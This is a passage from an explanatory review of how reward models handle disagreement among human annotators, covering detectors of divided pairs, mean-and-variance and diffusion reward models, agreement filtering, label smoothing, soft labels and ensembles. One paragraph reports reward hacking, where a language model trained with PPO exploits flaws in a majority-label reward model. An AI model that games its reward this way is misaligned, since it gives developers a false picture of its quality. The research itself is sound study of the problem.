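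Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features they had not chosen in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, on the differences between chosen and rejected responses. GPT-5 then described each feature in words. In PRISM, the features at the top right of the map corresponded to long, neutral responses that fully complied with the request. Those in the high-CM region corresponded to short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. This agrees with the SHAP results, but Verhoeven and colleagues call it tentative. They had trouble reproducing the features that earlier research had found with the same method, and got distinctive ones only after also training the autoencoder to predict a pair's region of the map. Between the top right and the high-CM region, where TM and TG are both moderate, the features corresponded to responses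 that took sides on controversial topics. Verhoeven and colleagues concluded that this is where users' preferences conflict.

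## Whether reward models can tell a divided pair from an agreed one

A perfectly calibrated reward model scores two responses 0.85 apart when annotators split seven to three between them, and equally when annotators split evenly. With such a model, a developer could find divided pairs by looking for small gaps in reward, without paying several people to judge each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether actual reward models work this way.

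### Confidence on agreed, tied and divided pairs

They trained separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some learned from the majority's choice for each pair and others from every annotator's label. They tested them on about 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, grouped by how the annotators had judged them. In agreed pairs, no annotator went against the majority's choice. In tied pairs, most annotators called the responses equally good. The other two groups were the diverging pairs and the strict group, in which some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

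For the Bradley-Terry models, confidence is the predicted probability of the response the reward model scored higher, so it is never below 0.5. The majority-label model for MultiPref averaged 0.79 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on ties. Training on all labels lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. On HelpSteer2 they fell less, from 0.75 to 0.72 on agreed pairs and from 0.67 to 0.63 on ties. The models' confidence therefore gave some indication of when two responses were about equally good, but it was roughly as high on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, whichever labels the models had trained on.

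Two other kinds of model behaved similarly. The first was a reward model trained by regression, which learns to predict HelpSteer2's 1–5 scores by minimising the squared error. The second was an LLM-as-a-judge, a language model that Zhang and colleagues prompted to compare the two responses and either name a winner or declare a tie. The regression figures below are average reward gaps for a model trained on combined scores.

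| Held-out pairs | Regression gap, HelpSteer2 | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1.57 | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Tied | 0.86 | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, strict group | 1.34 | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The regression model's gap on the strict group was 85% as large as its gap on agreed pairs. The judge picked a winner about as often when people were sharply split as when they agreed.

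One likely reason is that a large gap requires a visible difference between the responses, and tied pairs tend to contain two similar answers. When one response has 356 words and the other has 53, or one answers and the other refuses, annotators can disagree about which is better, and the reward model can score them differently.

### Small gaps as a test for disagreement

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a developer could pick out individual divided pairs, which average gaps don't show. They ranked the pairs from the smallest gap to the largest, treating those with the smallest gaps as most likely to be divided. At each point in the ranking, the curve plots the share of divided pairs flagged so far against the share of other pairs wrongly flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen divided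 pair ranks above a randomly chosen pair from the comparison group. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose two divided pairs have gaps of 0.2 and 1.5, and three agreed pairs have gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The first divided pair has a smaller gap than all three agreed pairs, and the second has a smaller gap than only one of them. The divided pair therefore has the smaller gap in four of the six comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.67.

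The table includes two larger public reward models, Skywork (27 billion parameters) and NVIDIA's Nemotron (70 billion). Both had been trained on HelpSteer2 data, so Zhang and colleagues tested them only on MultiPref. Accuracy is the share of all annotators' labels that the model's ranking matches.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
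|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Regression, combined scores | – | 0.488 | – | 66.9% |
| Skywork | 0.494 | – | 65.1% | – |
| Nemotron | 0.400 | – | 63.8% | – |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
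| Five-way classifier | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

None of the first five models does better than chance. The strict group makes up about 11% of MultiPref, so with 500 test pairs an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The Bradley-Terry results are therefore consistent with chance, while Nemotron's 0.400 is probably a real effect in the wrong direction. Training on all labels made the models less confident in general but did not help them identify the divided pairs.

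In a Bradley-Terry model, a smaller reward gap means higher prediction entropy. An AUROC below 0.5 means that divided pairs tended to have lower prediction entropy than the comparison pairs, even though annotators' choices on the divided pairs had high entropy. For Nemotron, the divided pair had the larger gap in 60% of comparisons between a divided pair and a comparison pair.

Whether Nemotron was more confident about divided pairs than about agreed ones depends on which pairs it was compared on. *Diverging Preferences* describes the task as separating significantly diverging pairs from high-agreement ones, which could include agreed ties. Ties have the smallest gaps, so including them would lower the AUROC. The regression model's results suggest that the comparison group did include ties or something like them. Its average gap was smaller on strictly divided pairs (1.34) than on agreed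 preferences (1.57), so comparing divided pairs with agreed preferences alone should probably have given an AUROC a little above 0.5, but the reported figure was 0.488.

If so, the results are less bad for scalar reward models than they look. Small reward gaps may distinguish divided pairs from clear preferences slightly better than chance, but fail to single out divided pairs because ties have even smaller gaps. A developer looking for small gaps would still mostly find pairs on which no annotator has a strong preference.

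### Predicting a spread as well as a score

A single gap can't distinguish a tie from an even split, because the right gap for both is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to output two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The reward that a random annotator would give is then a draw from a normal distribution, and the difference between responses A and B is also normal:

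reward of A − reward of B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ reflects that an annotator who likes one response will often like a similar one too. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant.

They then divided the range of possible differences into labels. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A, with the same cut-offs in B's favour. This gives a predicted share for each label. The training loss, a KL divergence, is lowest when the predicted shares match the annotators' shares.

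Suppose the short necklace answer has a mean 0.5 higher than the long one. The table shows the predicted labels for two different spreads.

| Label | Standard deviation of the difference: 0.5 | Standard deviation of the difference: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| Short answer slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| Long answer slightly better | 2% | 15% |
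| Long answer significantly better | 0% | 16% |

The first column describes a mild consensus and the second a sharp split, although the average preference is the same.

To rank pairs by how divided they are likely to be, Zhang and colleagues computed

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where a lower value suggests more disagreement. They tuned λ on 500 further pairs. The method scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 with no loss of accuracy compared with the Bradley-Terry models.

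An earlier mean-and-variance model by Siththaranjan and colleagues learns only from which response won. It ignores ties and the strength of preferences, and treats the two rewards as independent. It detected disagreement a little less well and was much less accurate, at 53.3% on MultiPref. The models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters. The strength labels seem a good candidate, because they are what separates the two columns in the necklace example.

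The best detector, at 0.648, was a classifier that predicts what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It measures disagreement by multiplying the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. If the predicted shares are 30% each, the product is 0.09, while a response that everyone is predicted to score 3 gets zero. This method needs training data with separate scores for each response, which most preference datasets lack.

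### What a developer could do with these detectors

Zhang and colleagues describe the gain over standard reward models as 0.16, but they measure it from a baseline below chance (0.5). Measured from chance, the gain on MultiPref is 0.115. Reversing Nemotron's ranking, so that large gaps count as suspicious, would give 0.600, nearly as good as the new method's 0.615. This is not a fair comparison, because the direction is chosen after seeing the answer. Still, if the comparison group contains many ties, any of these detectors may work partly by recognising pairs that aren't ties.

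A rough calculation shows how much a detector with a score of 0.615 would help. It assumes that a developer searches 500 pairs, of which 55 (11%) are strictly divided, and that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and other pairs. To catch half the divided pairs, the developer would have to flag about 179 pairs, of which about 28 would be divided. Picking 179 pairs at random would find about 20 divided pairs.

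Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore discard more than five useful pairs for every divided one. It makes more sense to send them to more annotators, because a false alarm then only adds a few extra judgements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove likely divided pairs or treat them specially during RLHF. They point out that a detector is cheaper than collecting several labels for every pair, but the detector still has to learn from pairs that several people judged.

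The target is also noisy. People are inconsistent and four annotators are a small sample, so some pairs would move in or out of the strict group if four new annotators judged them. Even a detector given the true population split would score below 1, so 0.615 understates, by an unknown amount, how well the model tracks the underlying disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues tried the classifier on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to real users' prompts. They scored responses from five leading models, ranked the prompts by average predicted disagreement, and read the top 5% (50 prompts). In 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user for clarification, and its response lost in five of the six.

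This is a sensible use of a weak detector, because only 50 prompts need checking and a person checks them. A count of such prompts in the other 95% of the benchmark would make the result more convincing, because if refusals were equally common there, the ranking would not have helped to find them.

### Ratings from 25 people

When a population is evenly split between two responses, the estimated share who prefer one has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four annotators and 10 points with 25 annotators. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements per item for 50 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat. For each prompt, annotators rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 pairwise labels. The entropy of annotators' choices was often high, which is unsurprising for prompts with no single correct answer.

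They then compared the average human judgement with scores from three kinds of model. For 56 language models, the score was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds a response. The other scores came from four language-model judges, including GPT-4o, and six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. All three kinds of score correlated substantially less well with human averages on items where annotators disagreed, and on responses of similar quality.

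Jiang and colleagues interpret this as poor calibration to people's differing preferences. But some of the drop would occur even if the models were equally accurate on all responses, because a correlation shrinks when the average human ratings vary less. Suppose those averages have a standard deviation of 1 and a model's scores equal them plus random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then 0.71, but it falls to 0.29 among responses whose average ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.3, although the model's errors are the same size.

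Selecting responses of similar quality restricts the range in this way. Selecting by disagreement probably does too, because responses with widely spread ratings have averages nearer the middle. A response that averages 4.8 out of 5, for example, must have received mostly 5s. The groups with the most disagreement were also small, ranging from the top 2% to the top 16% of 750 rated responses, or 15 to 120.

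For pairs, the measure of disagreement has a further flaw. With 25 annotators it is

disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / 25

If 13 people prefer one response and 12 the other, disagreement is 0.48. If all 25 call it a tie, disagreement is 0.50, the highest possible value. The supposedly divided group can therefore include pairs on which everyone agreed that neither response was better. Jiang and colleagues report similar results with other ways of selecting the items, so this formula can't fully explain their findings.

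A model's scores could correlate perfectly with the average rating even if the model cannot detect disagreement, because very different sets of ratings can have the same average. Infinity-Chat's individual ratings would test the mean-and-variance models much better than four labels per pair would, because they show how annotators' ratings are distributed.

### The variance that choices leave undetermined

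Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a problem with learning a variance from choices alone. In their version of the mean-and-variance model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. If 60% of people prefer A, the means could be 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1, or 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10. Statisticians call such a model unidentified, because even unlimited data can't determine its values.

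Changing the scale of every response in the same way would not by itself harm detection, since the ranking of pairs would stay the same. The problem is more serious when each response appears in only one pair, as in most preference data, because the scale could then differ from pair to pair and we couldn't tell from the choices. Zhang and colleagues' method partly avoids this by setting a scale with fixed cut-offs between ties, slight preferences and significant ones, so the share of annotators choosing each label gives some information about the spread.

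Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for each response, called anchors, which record whether it is above a low quality threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would place a response above the low threshold and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that the two shares determine the mean and standard deviation for every response.

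The proof requires the anchors to reflect how different people would judge the response. In a simulation with anchors drawn from the true distribution of judgements, the model recovered both the means and the spreads. But in the experiments on real preference data, the anchors came from thresholds on a single score for each response, given by either an existing reward model (Skywork) or a DeepSeek language model. A spread learned from those anchors may mostly reflect how hard that score is to predict, with human disagreement entering only through the preference labels.

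The method improved accuracy on RewardBench. With a three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, ordinary Bradley-Terry training reached 71.7%, the mean-and-variance model without anchors 73.2%, and the version with Skywork anchors 82.1%. But the anchors also pass on what Skywork learned about quality from its own much larger training. The baselines don't include a Bradley-Terry model given the same extra labels, which would have been the natural comparison. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model scored 58.2%, slightly below ordinary Bradley-Terry at 59.3%.

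Fang and colleagues show that the anchors weaken the correlation between the predicted means and spreads, which they take as evidence that the anchors separate quality from uncertainty. A weaker correlation is necessary if the spread is to add information, but random numbers would also be uncorrelated with the mean. They do not test whether the spread is larger for responses that people disagree about.

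They also used the spread to choose among candidate responses. When they subtracted a multiple of the spread from the mean, a separate reward model scored the chosen responses higher. If the spread does measure disagreement, this rule favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some love and others hate. We can't tell from another reward model's score whether that serves the people who disagree.

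### Reward distributions with several peaks

A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly fits the scores for a response that half of people love and half hate. It can only become wider, with its peak at a middling score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, let the distribution take any shape. They use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to train a small network to turn random noise step by step into a plausible set of reward scores for one response. A frozen language model reads the prompt and response, and the small network generates 32 sets of scores. Two clusters of samples, one low and one high, would suggest that people are divided.

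Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4 in their version. They counted an output as multimodal, or having more than one peak, if its samples fell into separated parts of the scale.

| Human ratings of the response | Multimodal outputs, helpfulness | Multimodal outputs, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
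| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Outputs with several peaks were more common when raters disagreed, but more than a third of the responses that people largely agreed on also produced them. Treating every multimodal helpfulness output as a sign of disagreement would give an AUROC of 0.59 for detecting ratings at least 2 points apart, and 0.63 for distinguishing responses with both low and high ratings from those with ratings at most 1 point apart. These figures are close to the 0.58–0.65 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with simpler models on HelpSteer2, although theirs concern preferences between two responses rather than ratings of a single response. People can disagree about how good each necklace answer is and still agree on which is better.

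A second test used the Wasserstein distance to compare the whole predicted distribution of ratings with the human one. This distance is roughly how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same overall mix of ratings for every response, so the model had learned something about particular responses. For correctness, the model also beat the baseline on this measure, but the baseline was slightly closer to the human distribution on two others.

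The settings used to generate the samples make the peaks harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues chose them for accuracy on a benchmark, and the best results came from a guidance scale of 7, which exaggerates the text's influence on the scores. A scale of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned, but it lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 57.6%. Using 50 denoising steps instead of 10 should also follow the learned distribution more closely, but it reduced accuracy to 51.3%. Some of the peaks may therefore come from the sampling procedure rather than from anything the model learned about people.

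Wang and colleagues also used the spread of the samples to decide which pairs to leave unjudged. Dropping the 30% of helpfulness pairs with the least certain predictions raised accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%. A scalar reward model can also leave a pair unjudged when the gap between its two scores is small, but the experiment did not compare the two methods. When the model had to pick one of several responses, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

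The model in the disagreement tests was trained on 569,000 examples with explicit scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Wang and colleagues trained another version on preference pairs alone. Because these pairs contain no scores, they gave the chosen and rejected responses fixed targets one point apart. A pair that divided people would therefore receive the same two targets as a pair on which everyone agreed.

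## How training choices change what is learned from disagreement

Most reward models still give each response a single score, but their developers can choose which pairs to train on, what target to set for each pair and how many times to repeat it. Each choice affects how much of the annotators' disagreement the model learns.

Held-out accuracy is a poor measure of how these choices disadvantage people in the minority. When annotators split seven to three in favour of the short necklace answer, a reward model that scores that answer higher matches all of the majority's labels and none of the minority's, which gives it 70% accuracy, the highest possible. Its accuracy would be the same if the developer had deleted the three dissenting labels before training.

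### Selecting pairs by agreement

The simplest way to handle disagreement is to discard the pairs that annotators disagree on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pipeline in which three people judge each pair and the developer discards pairs with less than 70% agreement. When three people choose between two responses, agreement is either 67% or 100%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs.

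Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree makes divided opinion look like consensus. If 70% of people prefer short answers, three random annotators will all pick the short one 34% of the time and the long one 3% of the time. Among the pairs that survive, the minority's share of the labels falls from 30% to 7%, and the reward gap between short and long answers that best fits the labels triples, from 0.85 to 2.54. Even if people are evenly divided, a quarter of the pairs pass the filter.

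In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early study, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether agreement makes for better training data. They used an OpenAI dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. In one pair, each summary got 11 votes, while in another all 22 votes went to the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs from those with several annotators. One set had the pairs with the most agreement, one had those with the least, one was spread across agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

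The spread set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set clearly the lowest. The low-agreement result is unsurprising, since any single label on an 11–11 pair is arbitrary. Gooding and Mansoor explain the spread set's advantage by arguing that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, for example because it is ungrammatical, and that a reward model learns little from such pairs about harder choices.

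They also compared the four reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall's tau for four qualities. Consistency here means that the summary matches the facts in its source.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
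| Spread of agreement levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on pairs that annotators agreed on worked best for factual consistency, while training on a set spread across agreement levels worked better for coherence and relevance. Chance may explain some of these differences, because a random sample also contains a range of agreement levels, yet its correlation with consistency was twice the spread set's.

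Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, later selected data using automatic scores instead of human agreement. They scored all the candidate responses to each prompt and kept the third of the data where the candidates' scores were similar and high on average. These prompts have several good answers in different styles, so they are probably the ones on which people's tastes differ most.

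They trained language models on the selected data without a separate reward model. With SimPO, a method similar to DPO, a Llama model trained on the selected third won 25.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark. It won 17.5% when trained on all the data, and 4.2% when trained on the third with the widest spread of scores. With DPO, the win rates for the selected third and the full data were about the same (17.7% and 18.2%).

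The labels came from GPT-4, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the summarisation result. A single judge may choose consistently between two good answers, giving a model a pattern to learn, whereas the labels of a crowd split 11–11 contain no such pattern. When Lee and colleagues used a dataset with human labels, every version had a win rate between 4.2% and 5.0%, hardly more than the 4.0% before preference training. The large gains from their method, which keeps the pairs that would divide people, therefore came from learning GPT-4's preferences between the answers in those pairs.

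### Flipping and smoothing labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tried to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding pairs. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH dataset, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, meaning the models tended to rank the rejected response higher even after training on the pair. In one pair with an average near zero, the user had asked for help with a running routine, and both responses asked what kind the user wanted.

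They then sorted the data by this average, divided it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than random guessing on held-out pairs, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Each of the other six tenths helped. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest two tenths, those pairs became useful training data.

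This does not mean that a fifth of the labels were mistakes. GPT-4 had cleaned the held-out set the researchers used for their analysis, so a reward model could gain accuracy by agreeing with GPT-4. A sincere minority preference can also look just like a misclick. Suppose seven people choose short answers about gifts and three choose long ones. Ten reward models that have learned to favour short answers may give the three dissenting labels negative gaps, and flipping those labels would make the vote unanimous.

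Training loss fell quickly to zero on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, and the researchers concluded that the reward model had learned surface patterns there. Softer targets kept the loss above zero and clearly improved held-out performance.

Label smoothing softens every target by the same amount. With a smoothing rate α, the loss is

loss = −(1 − α) ln p − α ln(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. If α is 0.1, the best p is 0.9 and the best gap is 2.20. A pair with one label then has a finite best gap, which limits how strongly a reward model can memorise it. The ranking stays the same, so smoothing does not make the minority's response score higher.

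In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how much label noise reward models can tolerate by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in four datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model whose best accuracy was 65% would fall to about 51%. They nevertheless describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

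As more labels were flipped, the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, because flipping labels at a rate α gives the same expected loss as label smoothing with α. The reward gap that minimises this loss shrinks as α rises, but it does not change direction until half the labels are flipped.

Unlike randomly flipped labels, disagreement between people follows patterns that a reward model can learn. For example, someone who likes long answers will choose them repeatedly. A reward model's tolerance of random flips is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a minority's preferences.

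### Soft labels

Soft labels adjust the target to each pair. The loss uses the smoothing formula, with the minority's share of the votes in place of α. The table compares the best gaps for a majority label, a majority label with smoothing of 0.1, and a soft label.

| Split among ten annotators | Majority label | Smoothed majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | No limit | 2.20 | No limit |
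| 9 to 1 | No limit | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 7 to 3 | No limit | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| 6 to 4 | No limit | 2.20 | 0.41 |

Fang and colleagues directly compared soft and majority labels among the baselines for their variance model. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower score is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. These are the results for Llama models of three sizes trained on MultiPref.

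| Parameters | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Soft | 44.7% | 55.6% | 0.248 |
| 1 billion | Majority | 58.6% | 56.2% | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| 3 billion | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | Soft | 72.6% | 60.4% | 0.234 |
| 8 billion | Majority | 69.0% | 59.9% | 0.275 |

Soft labels did not reliably improve accuracy. On RewardBench, they lowered it for the two smaller models and raised it for the largest. They improved the PPE-P Brier scores at all three sizes. Models trained on majority labels were so overconfident about human preferences that always predicting 50% would have scored better. Soft labels usually improved calibration on the other datasets too, with some exceptions on HelpSteer2.

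Better calibration may matter more later in training. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model with PPO, the reward model trained on majority labels soon led to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward. The one trained on soft labels held up better. However, a larger reward model judged the outputs, so the result doesn't show that people in the minority were better off. Fang and colleagues had also discarded every pair with a tied vote, so the most divided pairs were not used in training.

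A soft label preserves the size of the minority, but the majority's response still gets the higher score. To preserve the minority's ranking as well, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes training several reward models and giving each a weight, so that the weighted share of models preferring a response matches the share of people who prefer it. For the necklace pair, a model with a weight of 0.7 could favour the short answer and one with a weight of 0.3 the long one.

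The researchers train these models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first model ranks the short answer higher, the ensemble predicts that 100% of people prefer it. The actual share is 70%, so the error pushes the next model towards the long answer. The researchers then adjust all the weights.

On held-out prompts from four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the share of annotators preferring each answer more closely than any single ranking could. This is a weak test, because a single ranking implies that everyone prefers the same answer. When annotators split seven to three, even the best ranking is off by 30 percentage points, while an ordinary reward model that predicts 70% has no error. The researchers did not compare their ensembles with predictions of this kind.

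An ensemble is useful in practice because a developer can train a separate language model with each reward model and let users choose between them, though this costs several times as much as training one. The reward models may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same shares. A further theorem shows that developers can remove reward models with extreme preferences without losing much calibration. That could keep out harmful views, but it could also remove the views of a small minority that disagrees with everyone else on most questions.

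Two experiments from 2026 compared in more detail ways of using several labels per example, but they trained classifiers, not reward models. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on photographs that many people had labelled. One version used each image's vote shares as soft labels. Others used a single vote per image and changed it between passes through the data.

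With only five to 50 votes per image, training on one vote at a time and changing it between passes predicted the full set of human labels better than training on soft labels. With ten votes, for example, cycling through them gave a loss of 0.537, against 0.579 for soft labels. With all the votes, drawing one at random on each pass did about as well as soft labels (0.505 against 0.510), and both did much better than smoothing (0.626) or majority labels (0.728). The benefit depended on changing the label often. When each randomly drawn vote was kept for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

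These classifiers made 200 passes through the data. A reward model that makes only one pass would train on one randomly chosen vote for each pair, so soft labels are then the more practical way to use all the votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether plain label smoothing could replace extra annotators. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli measured how well the entropy of a classifier's predictions correlated with the entropy of the human labels. The correlation was 0.64 when the classifier was trained on soft labels, 0.49 with majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five smoothing rates. Smoothing made the classifier less confident in general but did not help it predict which items people disagree on.

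About ten annotators per item were enough to get most of the improvement in matching the human distribution, but ranking items by how much people disagreed required 20 to 50.

Reward models have not shown the same benefit. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label, but the models still failed to identify the pairs that divided annotators. This may be because preference datasets such as MultiPref have only three to five labels per pair. It may also be because a scalar reward model has to give the same reward gap to two responses that annotators agree are equally good and two that split annotators evenly.

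### Disagreement estimated by a language model

Most developers have only one label per pair, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used a language model to estimate the missing ones. Llama-3 70B judged each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its output. The researchers turned the ten votes into a margin:

m = |votes for the first response − 5| / 5

The margin is 1 if all ten votes agree, 0.4 if they split seven to three and 0 if they split evenly. As in *Llama 2*, the loss subtracts the margin from the reward gap, so the pairs that seem least controversial need the widest gaps.

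To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. On prompts with several valid answers, the method raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63. On two datasets not in the training data, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49. It barely changed on prompts with one correct answer. The largest gain was on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but that test had only 25 pairs, so the gain may be due to chance. The three people were also guessing at others' preferences, so the test did not compare the model's predictions with people's actual choices.

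The margin is the same whichever response the votes favoured. If all ten synthetic votes go to the long necklace answer and the human annotator picked the short one, the margin is still 1, and the reward model is trained to score the short answer well above the long one. This protects a minority preference that the language model didn't predict, but it also reinforces the error if the annotator misclicked.

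The margin also does not limit the score gap when votes on a pair are split, because at a margin of zero the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps pushing the scores apart. Padmakumar and colleagues present the method as a cheap substitute for collecting more human labels, and warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent groups of users.

### Training once on each pair

Repeating the training data gives a reward model more chances to memorise each label. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, says that reward model performance collapsed on a second pass through the data, and attributes this to memorisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends a single pass, and warns that validation accuracy above 75% often means a reward model has overfitted to quirks in the labels.

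Other teams have trained for longer without such a collapse. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues trained on PRISM and Community Alignment lost only two or three percentage points of held-out accuracy between the first pass and the third. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses two passes, while limiting training to avoid brittle reward patterns. Fang and colleagues also made two passes over three of their datasets, but saved the model every 50 steps and kept the version that did best on held-out data. A single pass is therefore a sensible default, and a developer who wants more passes can monitor held-out performance and stop when it gets worse.

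The number of training passes can also understate repetition. If ten people judge the necklace pair and the developer enters their labels as ten examples, the reward model trains on the same two responses ten times in one pass. Combining the ten judgements into one soft label uses all of them but trains the model on the text only once per pass.

Cohere combines soft targets with two stages of training. The first stage uses about 4 million samples. The second uses about 350,000 samples of higher quality, with a peak learning rate 13 times lower. In the second stage, some targets depend on how strongly people preferred the chosen response, and others come from a group of models. Pairs with a trusted winner get a target of 0.999, and trusted ties get 0.5. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two responses' rewards is 6.9 for pairs with a trusted winner and 0 for trusted ties.

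Many developers drop ties because neither response won. Training on ties with a target of 0.5 teaches the reward model that the differences between the two responses should not change the score. If one response in a tied pair is much longer, for example, training on the tie weakens a general preference for length. A pair that split annotators evenly would also get a target of 0.5, so this method does not distinguish indifference from disagreement.

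When the group of models contradicted a human label, Cohere moved that pair to the first stage. This is less drastic than flipping the label, but it leaves the final stage with fewer of the human choices that models contradict, which are likely to include minority preferences. The finished reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench and 72.3% on RMB, another benchmark. These scores reflect all of Cohere's training choices together, so they don't isolate the effect of any one choice.

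Repeating training examples less often probably does little harm to people with minority preferences. A reward model that memorises one person's choice of a long answer about necklaces has not learned to recognise other people with the same taste, so it will usually still favour short answers for them.

### Choosing what to hold out

All of these methods need to be tested on unseen data, and what the score means depends on which data is unseen. If a developer holds out random pairs from PRISM, the training data may include other turns of the same conversations. A reward model could then score well partly because it was trained on the same users or topics. Comparing this score with one from a stricter split shows how much of the performance depends on what the training and test sets share.

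| What the developer holds out | What training and test data can still share | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Users, conversations, topics and writing styles | Memorisation of individual pairs |
| All pairs from some prompts | Users and writing styles | Preferences tied to particular questions |
| All pairs from some users | Topics and writing styles | Reliance on clues to particular people |
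| Some annotators' labels on the same pairs | The text of the pairs | Labels that depend on who was asked |
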